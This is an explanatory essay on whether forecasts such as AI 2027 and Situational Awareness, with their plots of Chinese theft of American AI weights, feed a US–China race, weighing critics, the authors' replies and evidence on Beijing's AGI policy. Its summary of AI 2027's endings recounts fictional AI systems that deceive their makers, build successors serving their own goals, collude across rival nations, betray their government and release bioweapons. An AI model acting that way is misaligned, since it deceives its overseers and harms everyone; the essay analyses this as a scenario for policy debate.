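# Do AI scenarios about Chinese model theft feed a US–China race? The objection, the replies and the reception

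## What happens in the theft scenarios, and what do critics object to?

In several of the most widely read forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), China steals advanced AI from an American company, and the contest between the two countries becomes faster and more dangerous. The best known of these theft scenarios is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 3 April 2025. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay with Chinese spying near the centre of its argument. Anthropic's later *2028 AI leadership* presents two scenarios, and in one of them China gains the advantage with the help of American computing power.

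Critics say these scenarios feed the race they describe. The *AI 2027* team replies that it is forecasting and warning, and in July 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal for a US–China deal to delay the most powerful AI.

### What there is to steal

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training a model is slow and expensive, but anyone who copies the finished file can run the model on their own machines. Weight theft means copying that file without permission. A spy can also steal algorithmic secrets, the methods and design choices a company uses to train its models, and some of these are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Distillation, which requires no spy, means training a model on the outputs of someone else's so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Much of the argument over these scenarios depends on distinguishing these terms,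 since proof that a Chinese company distilled an American model would not be proof that Chinese agents had stolen one.

Stolen weights are of little use without compute, meaning computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. The United States uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

One stolen file matters so much in these stories because even a short lead in AI might prove decisive. Both sets of authors expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, to take over AI research itself. Better AI would then build still better AI, in a burst of progress that they call an intelligence explosion. This would end in superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The first country to get there might hold what the philosopher Nick Bostrom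 named, in 2014, a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner has similar phrases. If the premise is right, a few months' lead is worth a great deal of risk to gain or to keep, which is why the governments in these stories act as they do.

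### The China thread of *AI 2027*

The scenario has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, is another former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely for AGI when they published; their median estimates were somewhat later. To avoid singling out real companies, they invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a leading Chinese one, DeepCent. OpenBrain's models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

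In late 2025 OpenBrain already wants to beat both China and its American competitors, and it builds Agent-1 mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its executives realise that if China stole Agent-1's weights, Chinese research could go nearly 50% faster. OpenBrain has only the security of an ordinary technology company, far less than it would need against a determined state.

In AI 2027, China commits to a major AI push in mid-2026. At that point it holds about 12% of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's best by about six months. AI 2027 defends that figure in a footnote. The real Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released a comparable model, but the footnote argues that OpenAI had probably had something similar in-house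 for some time, so the true gap was wider than it looked.

The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has so far preferred factories to software, but hawks in the Party now tell him he can no longer ignore the AI race. He starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. The best researchers begin to gather around DeepCent, which gets a vast new data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Other Party members talk of blockading or invading Taiwan, the source of most American AI chips. These steps don't solve China's problem with algorithms, because DeepCent's weaker models are less help in finding new ones. So the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better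 model that they may not be able to steal.

The Chinese agents wait before stealing a model. By January 2027 Agent-2 is tripling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, but the company does not release it to the public. In February OpenBrain shows it to US officials, who are most interested in its hacking skills. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President decides against it and instead adds security requirements to a defence contract, too late to make a difference. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 using insiders and hacking. An AI monitor detects the transfer, the company tells the White House, and the sense of an arms race grows. Russia also tries to steal the model, but fails.

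The President retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage because China has put 40% of its AI compute in the Tianwan zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. At OpenBrain, military and intelligence personnel join the security team. In May the government demands security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their roles or their jobs, the last group for fear that they would blow the whistle. As a result of the theft, OpenBrain loses some of the staff most likely to object if something went wrong with the AI itself.

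By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. The stolen weights are only part of the reason the gap is this small, because Chinese spies had also passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American wiretaps caught the last of the spies. China's share of world compute has fallen to 10%, against 70% for all US companies combined. DeepCent's AIs make its research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's AIs make its research 25 times faster, so the gap is more likely to widen again than to close.

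Both governments prepare to escalate. Washington has a plan to seize the data centres of lagging American companies and give them to OpenBrain, and it asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. In Beijing, the hawks want action against Taiwan, while the doves propose a second theft. American diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like, and China, afraid of losing, has good reason to want one. But US officials would rather extend their lead, and China's overtures fail. Soon afterwards the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and AI 2027 recommends neither.

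In this plot, the theft keeps China close enough to frighten the White House, even though China has only a tenth of the world's compute. It also gives the two governments their first occasion to attack each other's AI programmes. Without the theft, China, which was already falling behind on algorithms, would presumably have fallen further behind, and American officials would have had more room to slow down when they began to doubt their own AI.

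### Espionage in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner writes as an advocate. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would bring military dominance, that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, and that the United States therefore has to win. In 2024 he rated the best Chinese models as equal to those of second-tier American labs. But he thought China had a clear way to become competitive again once its leaders took AGI seriously, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

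The building half of that strategy relies on Chinese industry. Chinese factories could already make a generation of chips that Aschenbrenner considered good enough, though more expensive to use, and in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. The stealing half would cancel the main American advantage, the lead in algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected this lead to become worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and he thought the labs were hardly guarding it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. He thought such leaks were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

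He ranked the theft of weights second in urgency, though not in importance. A thief who took GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have gained little. He worried most about a later theft, once a lab has a model that can do AI research by itself. China could copy that model, run it at scale and begin its own intelligence explosion, even from far behind, and the American lead would vanish. Beijing might then skip safety precautions to finish first, and Washington, fearing that, would have to hurry too.

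He therefore insisted that a narrow win is not good enough. A lead of one or two years would let the United States stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but a lead of one or two months would leave no time to stop. To readers who worried that heavy security would slow American labs, he replied that the country would do better to work at 90% of its research speed and keep its secrets than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. His remedies include isolated data centres, intensive vetting of staff and close government involvement, because he doubted that private companies could hold off a Chinese intelligence service that had made them its top priority.

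He expected little from diplomacy in the meantime. An international safety treaty "seems fanciful" to him because, if a few months' advantage decides everything, each party can gain too much by cheating, and each knows that the other knows it. But he thought that once it was clear the United States would win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer China a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

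As in *AI 2027*, theft shrinks the lead, and a smaller lead leaves no time for safety. Aschenbrenner explicitly argues from this for better security and a longer American lead, whereas *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy. An objection to the policy does not automatically count against the forecast.

### The objection in three parts

Critics often object to race framing in general, not just to these two texts. Race framing is the habit of describing AI development mainly as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. Critics make three claims about it, concerning the facts, the effect on policy and the options that get overlooked. Any of these could be true without the others. China might in fact be racing, and a vivid story about it could still lead governments into mistakes. A story might also be badly wrong about China but have no effect on what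 anyone thinks.

The factual claim is that these writers assume a rivalry they ought to demonstrate. Its most prominent advocate is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher. He argues, in a passage quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, while the strong versions of the US–China story come almost exclusively from the West. He does see a race to AGI, but among mostly American companies. He concludes that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote and includes *Situational Awareness* among the texts that spread the idea. In the same article, Matt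 Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that American policymakers are working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China wants.

This is mostly a claim about China today. Both theft scenarios begin with a Chinese leadership that has not yet fully committed to the contest, and both predict that it will. A fair test of the claim therefore has to consider that prediction as well as the present.

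The claim about policy is that theft scenarios strengthen hawks, whatever their authors intend. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), presses it hardest against that text. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing sceptic of current AI methods, mostly approves of the authors' wish to alarm people into acting. He thinks the result is the reverse of what they want. Plots that lean so heavily on conflict between China and the United States are, he writes, "feeding the worst fears of hawks" in both countries. Governments then give more money and power to the companies that are racing and spend less on reducing the risks. (He has a separate complaint, that talk of imminent AGI helps those companies raise funds, which would apply even if the story never mentioned China.)

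Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, had made a related case against Aschenbrenner. He argued that leaders who believe a struggle for survival will be over in a few years can justify almost anything, and recalled how fear of communism had led the United States to support coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam. He feared steps such as the nationalisation of labs and limits on foreign researchers. Kannegieter also believed that AGI was much further off than Aschenbrenner supposed, but his political worry doesn't depend on that belief, because leaders who correctly expected superintelligence soon would feel the same temptation.

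Other critics make the point in terms of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay of July 2024, draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who distinguished between treating a danger as a threat to the nation, which leads to military force and deterrence, and treating it as a threat to all of humanity. Sears thought that the national version had repeatedly won in the twentieth century, and that this was why governments had failed to remove existential dangers. The essay argues that Aschenbrenner's narrative is "performative", meaning that his description of a dangerous world makes that world more likely.

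That would make the narrative a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that helps bring about what it predicts because people act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the simplest version, in which a China that is not racing may feel compelled to start once the race narrative takes hold. Contributors to an essay collection from Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project go further. They hold that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself and narrow political choices, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (June 2026). If they are right, evidence that China is racing would not settle the matter, because the framing might be part of the cause.

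Critics also claim that such stories obscure the option of cooperation. Marcus complains that in *AI 2027* working with China "is never even considered", and he suggests an international research effort on AI safety, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together. The scenario's treaty talk in August 2027 bears on whether his complaint is literally true. Others worry more about the effect on real diplomacy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". In the same article, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the US government had published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for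 people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That plan is official policy, so the anecdote shows how race language can weaken advocates of caution abroad, but not that a theft scenario has done so.

Aschenbrenner is easier to criticize here than *AI 2027*, since he says outright that a deal should wait until America is clearly winning. Plan A would instead have the two governments agree while the outcome is still open. It would rely on verification, the technical and human checks that let each party to an agreement see whether the other is complying.

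## Does AI 2027 assume a race, or warn against one?

AI 2027 does both. It starts from a contest between the United States and China, and in the ending Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote first, that contest kills almost everyone on Earth. Both the critics who complain that it takes rivalry for granted and the admirers who call it a warning are therefore right. It is harder to say whether its premises are fair to China, and whether readers take away the warning or the assumption of rivalry.

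### A race with two runners

In *AI 2027*, only two AI projects still matter by the summer of 2027. The other American companies start three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In July 2027 they release models approaching what OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby unsuccessfully for rules that would slow OpenBrain down. After that they matter mainly as owners of data centres that the government might seize.

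Max Harms objected to this in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of losing control of AI. He expects the leading American companies to stay close together, because their researchers change jobs, publish results and talk at parties. The *AI 2027* team replied on its blog that most industries have a leader, and that an intelligence explosion would turn even a small lead in time into a big gap in capabilities. Gatlen, a reader who posted a long response to the scenario, noticed that if small leads grow so fast, DeepCent should fall out of contention just as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do, yet it is still only two months behind in the autumn.

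In AI 2027, China has pooled its companies' researchers and chips and has stolen Agent-2's weights, which OpenBrain's American competitors don't have. The theft keeps China close to OpenBrain and leaves it as the only serious competitor. This turns a contest among mostly American companies, which is the race Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks is really under way, into a contest between two states. Anyone who doubts the theft therefore has some reason to doubt the two-country race. Gatlen doubts the theft, at least so early in the story, because freely available models are perhaps a year behind the best private ones and China might prefer to save its best-placed spies for a much more advanced model.

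### How Washington behaves

AI 2027 seems unlikely to be recommending a race, given how it portrays the American side. Washington responds to the theft with measures that include security clearances, and OpenBrain loses its AI safety sympathisers as a result. By the autumn, only about ten people in the company's secret project have at least a year's experience with the central problem of keeping an AI smarter than its makers on their side.

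America's allies know very little. OpenBrain had agreed to let a British government institute examine its models before deployment, but the company counts only public release as deployment, so London doesn't find out what OpenBrain is running internally. In August, Washington gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3, hoping for their goodwill in a future conflict. Then in October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The allies realise that they have been looking at obsolete systems. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. (China's part here is double-edged, because Chinese and Russian propaganda bots are also feeding the American public's anger about AI.)

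Inside OpenBrain, the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands what is going on. Less worried colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. They regard a last-minute treaty as extreme and unlikely. A committee of company and government representatives makes the decision, and the story branches depending on how it votes.

### Two endings and two false treaties

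In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve those goals. By November DeepCent is three months behind and China is desperate for both countries to slow down. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of the AI itself. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and the race continues.

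Over the next year, each country's AI persuades its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm. In 2029 they make peace and, at the AIs' suggestion, agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The treaty is a cover for a bargain between the two misaligned AIs, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

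In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it five times as much expertise in the problem. They catch Agent-4 in a series of contradictory lies, shut it down and help build a safer model whose reasoning people can read. In this ending, humanity is saved because OpenBrain lets outsiders in, reversing the secrecy that followed the theft.

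But it also uses up the American lead. In November, with DeepCent catching up, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to shut down five other American companies' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. By December the two projects' AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China, afraid that the American lead will soon be too large to close, again wants a mutual slowdown, and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, an international regulator and a merged research project. Engineers in both countries have been working on ways to enforce an agreement, but neither government fully trusts these methods or wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing. In February 2028 OpenBrain's newest AI gives the President several options, including a compromise.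 He chooses another, "We win, they lose", a slogan AI 2027 borrows from the investor Marc Andreessen.

The treaty that follows in July is also false, but this time it fools only the Chinese government. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China. It agrees with the American AI, which is loyal to its makers, to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra per cent of the resources in outer space. The American AI reports all this to the White House, while Beijing hears only about a generous peace treaty that serves as a decoy. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, the Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is plainly under American control.

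Neither ending of AI 2027 has the US and Chinese governments negotiate a deal that both understand. In the bad ending, Chinese and American people are victims of the same mistake. The hopeful ending requires the Chinese government to fall, which helps explain why some Chinese readers have complained of bias.

Marcus is wrong to complain that nobody in the story considers working with China. One option the diplomats discuss in December 2027 is a "CERN for AI", which is very close to what he proposes. An appendix to *AI 2027* explains how each country could check on the other. The simplest method would be for both to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it, though this would be extremely costly. A country that hid 5% of its chips could still do research, but only at roughly 5% of its former speed. A less drastic method would be to fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that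 report what the chips are doing. The appendix also covers spying and AI lie detectors for officials, and it treats politics as the main obstacle. Marcus could more fairly complain that the governments repeatedly consider cooperation but never achieve it.

### Why is only American AI ever safe?

The blogger SE Gyges noticed that Chinese AI always turns out misaligned in the story, while American AI has at least a chance of turning out well. Readers who worry about losing control of AI can then support the same policy as readers who want America to beat China. Gyges thinks this is no coincidence, because OpenAI benefits from talk of an arms race, which can justify public funding and light regulation, and Kokotajlo worked there for years, surrounded by the company's worldview.

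Gyges does not accuse Kokotajlo of dishonesty, and the charge would be hard to support, since Kokotajlo risked a large amount of his own equity rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI. One defender adds that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before he joined the company, and that most of his co-authors have never worked at an AI lab. Where the pattern came from matters less than whether it is really there and what causes it within the story.

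In AI 2027, American AI is aligned in one of the two endings and DeepCent's in neither, but the cause is DeepCent's position in the race. In the slowdown ending, the company suspects that its model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it cannot stop to check without falling further behind. It also has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August. Chinese leaders talk themselves into a method that is supposed to make the AI safe without slowing development. The American committee makes much the same mistake in the race ending, when it accepts a few quick fixes and carries on. AI 2027 could have included the same scene about an American company that was losing to a Chinese one.

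Gyges has a point, though, because neither branch of AI 2027 gives China a lead comfortable enough to let it be cautious, or has China stop its own AI while Washington presses ahead. The United States is the only country that readers see slow down and benefit from it. But AI 2027 also shows the General Secretary offering to pause because he is frightened of misalignment, while the American President prefers to keep winning. A writer who simply wanted to flatter America would probably have left that scene out.

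### The opposite complaint

Harms thinks the scenario underrates China. In his MIRI essay, he calls the heading "China Wakes Up" evocative but misleading, since societies mostly change their minds gradually. He expects China to be thinking hard about AI by mid-2026, but to be content to follow slightly behind while it builds infrastructure. He is not convinced that Chinese researchers are falling further behind, or that they feel they are. He would not be surprised if China were level with the United States or even ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for its shortage of chips.

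He also doubts that China would steal the weights. He thinks it would happily use spies to collect algorithmic secrets but would be less eager to sacrifice those spies for a set of weights. Yet he says this hardly matters to the plot, because if American intelligence saw China nationalising its AI companies, the US government might react in much the same way. If he is right, removing the theft would remove an act of Chinese aggression from the story, but the two governments would still race out of fear of each other.

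Other readers agreed that *AI 2027* was too confident of an American lead. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. The *AI 2027* team acknowledged that many people shared his doubts and promised to make its case in more detail. It also conceded that many of Harms's points were good, but its short reply did not address his comments about China falling behind.

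These criticisms are compatible with the charge that the scenario exaggerates the Chinese threat, because a country can be highly capable without being intent on winning a race to superintelligence. Harms disputes AI 2027's estimate of what China can do, while critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh dispute its account of what China wants. Still, a correction in Harms's direction would make the forecast more alarming to American hawks, even if it made it more accurate.

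### The authors' defence

AI 2027 answers the charge of stoking a race mainly by saying that its goal is "predictive accuracy". A footnote addresses the suspicion of a self-fulfilling prophecy. It says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, emphatically denies that AI 2027 does this, and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The authors also say they were not aiming at any particular ending. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the whole draft and began again, many times over.

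*AI 2027* states in a note that the slowdown ending is not a plan and that its authors do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they do think the committee should vote to slow down. They invited people to write competing scenarios and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Kokotajlo has since described the government in the story as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists.

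There is little reason to doubt that AI 2027 is sincere. Gatlen asked whether its authors had shaped parts of the story for influential readers such as China hawks, who might recoil from American and Chinese AIs working together, but guessed that the text closely reflects what they believe. They were not neutral about the competition, however. In their reply to critics, they cited the Trump administration's move to stop China from getting Nvidia's H20 AI chips as a sign that the administration could take advice from smart people.

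The research behind AI 2027 is harder to assess. The roughly 25 tabletop exercises and the comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in the technical field, show considerable effort. But the exercises show what participants think Chinese leaders would do, so their value as evidence about China depends on how much the people playing China know about it. Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the games had turned out. These would help a lot, since they could show how often players reached an agreement instead of racing.

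The forecasting defence also works better for the race ending than for the slowdown ending. The authors reached the race ending by asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, they first chose an outcome in which humans were still in control, then looked for the most likely way to get there from the same bad starting point. They found this harder and admit to making optimistic technical assumptions. Harms thinks the result is full of miracles.

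The American victory in that ending therefore reflects a judgement as well as a prediction. The authors think that, by October 2027 in their story, American dominance is more likely to lead to human control than an honest bargain with Beijing. They may be right, but the judgement is partly about China, and critics can fairly dispute it. The authors also acknowledge a danger in the victory, saying in an appendix that the small committee in charge of the American AIs could plausibly keep its power and end democracy.

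### How a warning can become a call to compete

A forecast can be reasonable at every step and still leave a misleading impression. The *AI 2027* team gave an example in its reply to a reader who had written a slower scenario. It imagined that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass unrest each had a 30% chance of occurring. A story that always takes the most likely next step would leave out all three, even though at least one would be more likely than not to happen.

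The same arithmetic applies to diplomacy. On the path to the race ending, China seeks or supports a halt in August, October and November 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt had an independent 30% chance of producing a deal. The chance that all three would fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A deal would then be more likely than not, but a scenario that followed the likelier outcome at each step would still contain none. In practice the failures would tend to go together, because the same President would be refusing each time, so the chance of a deal would be lower than this. Still, a reader who sees every approach fail may decide that diplomacy with China is hopeless, when the authors need only have thought each failure more likely than not.

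AI 2027 also gives the theft far more space than diplomacy. The theft has its own chapter and a technical note, which describes about 25 servers each leaking about 4% of the file in under two hours. China's approach to American diplomats in August gets less than a sentence. The two forecasts could be equally good, but readers will probably remember the theft better.

Gyges believes that the thriller writing in *AI 2027* drowned out its message about safety, and that people broadly take the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China. Gyges's main example is JD Vance, the US Vice President, who has read *AI 2027* and still worried that China would not join an American pause, but one reader's reaction cannot show how people in general took the scenario.

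A more basic reason a sincere warning might encourage racing is that the case against racing depends on believing that the AI will be misaligned. The characters' case for racing needs only the belief that superintelligence brings military dominance and that China is close behind. A reader who believes this but doesn't expect misalignment will find a story in which America should guard its weights and go faster. *AI 2027* acknowledges such readers. It notes in a footnote that most of the leading AI companies are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, because they expect that the AIs will not be misaligned.

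In the MIRI essay, Harms considers the risk that gloomy forecasts bring about what they describe. He agrees that it is very important not to assume that countries must race or cannot make binding agreements. But he thinks forecasters should tell the truth as they see it, and he finds the race ending far truer than the alternative. He adds that people will abandon racing only once it is common knowledge why racing is a bad strategy, and that documents like AI 2027 help to spread that knowledge. This is a good reason to publish the race ending, but a weaker defence of the slowdown ending, in which the President chooses to defeat China and the choice works out well for most people.

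In 2025 the authors promised policy recommendations of their own that would be quite different from either branch, and Plan A came out 15 months after the scenario. Until then, the only example readers had of things going well was an ending in which America deceives China and wins.

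## Is China racing and stealing as the stories suppose?

If China is racing to superintelligence and stealing American AI to get there, writers can hardly be blamed for depicting it. But the racing and the stealing need separate evidence, because a country could steal AI just to help its companies, or race without stealing anything.

"Racing" can also mean different things. Few people dispute that China wants a strong AI industry, or that some Chinese companies hope to build AGI. The theft scenarios go further and assume that China's leaders come to believe superintelligence will settle the balance of power within a few years. In *AI 2027*, those leaders pool the country's researchers and chips to avoid losing.

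### The case that Beijing is not racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* is about this stronger kind of race. In passages that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces, he accepts that AI might plausibly one day let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely, but he disputes that both countries are already competing for that lead. He writes that this story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", which leaves open the possibility that it could become true.

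Ó hÉigeartaigh gave more of his evidence in a 2025 article for The Wire China, written with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent or that current methods would be enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese crash programme comparable to the Manhattan Project. The government was mainly trying to spread AI through the economy so that the country could rely less on cheap exports. In April 2025 it also passed a law promising private companies stronger protection, which makes it less likely that it was preparing to nationalise them.

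Americans who say that China is racing have not always given evidence for it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's annual report for evidence of this and found none. In *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*, an essay that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, he wrote that the report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that the United States race to build it.

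Lovely said that he had not shown the opposite. He had pointed to a Chinese government plan from 2017, which set a target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030. That looked to him like ordinary industrial ambition, but he later agreed that a document that old was not the best guide to China's present intentions. He still thought it telling that the commission had offered no evidence. It might have known of secret intelligence that it could not publish, but readers had no way to tell.

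The claim that China is racing to build AGI was also made before there was much evidence for it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

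Alvin Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, he argues that the two countries have different goals. He says American companies are chasing AGI, while Chinese companies put "good enough" AI into as many products as they can and compete fiercely with one another to survive. He also says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025.

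His best evidence concerns chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying them, and remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably have wanted every chip it could get. But Beijing may have been thinking of a longer contest, in which relying on American chips would be a weakness.

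Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares. The comparison holds only if no country can reach superintelligence alone and keep the advantage. Graylin believes this because he expects rivals to copy any breakthrough within months, but Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* dispute it. He also estimates that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind American ones, down from 12 to 14 months. If so, China is closer than DeepCent is at the start of *AI 2027*, whatever its leaders intend. He accepts that the state can direct Chinese AI companies when it thinks a critical national interest is at stake.

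Graylin was blunter in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, where he used an expletive to dismiss the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down. China has not yet faced that choice, so his confidence rests on his reading of its priorities.

### The case that AGI is already a priority

Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, reads the same government's documents very differently. He calls AGI a top priority for the Party and rejects the choice between AGI and practical applications, arguing that the Party wants both. In his account, applications bring growth and public support, frontier research gives China abilities that no foreign government can withhold, and each helps to fund or justify the other.

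Johnson traces the idea from the 2017 plan, which included research on general AI models, to April 2025, when Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, to "win the advantage" in AI. Local governments were more explicit. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures for pooling computing power and exploring new paths to AGI, and in 2025 Shanghai launched its own AGI programme. He also quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, who said that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes an NBC News report that treated Alibaba's public pursuit of both as a challenge to the view that China cares only about applications.

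This shows that Chinese officials pay attention to AGI, but it is weaker evidence that they are racing for what Americans mean by the term. Transformer points out that the Chinese phrase translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a technology with many uses. Some of Johnson's inferences also require a generous reading of his sources. He acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term, but says the speech presupposed it. When the industry ministry told officials to plan for general-purpose models in manufacturing, he took this to mean that AGI had become part of industrial strategy.

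The Beijing institute is openly trying to build AGI with state support. But its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that adding more computing power to language models will produce it, and believes that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. An institute that follows this theory has less use for the weights of an American language model than DeepCent does.

### What the plans pay for

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ plan, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. According to Johnson, the plan promotes AI models for scientific research, companies designed around AI from the start, and AI agents in public administration, goals he describes as "AGI-linked". Transformer reports that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Johnson infers the link to AGI from the kinds of AI the plan promotes.

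The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths" towards AGI. Transformer considers this wording too cautious to commit the government to any approach. Still, the mention of AGI in the country's main planning document gives some support to Johnson's argument, made five months earlier, that AGI was becoming an explicit policy goal.

The sums these sources mention don't suggest a crash programme for superintelligence. Johnson describes competitions, research centres and provincial subsidies, some worth several million dollars. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a much larger commitment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, but this covers robotics as well as AI. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion when Transformer published its article in May 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer also found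 no concerted government effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI in the American manner would need.

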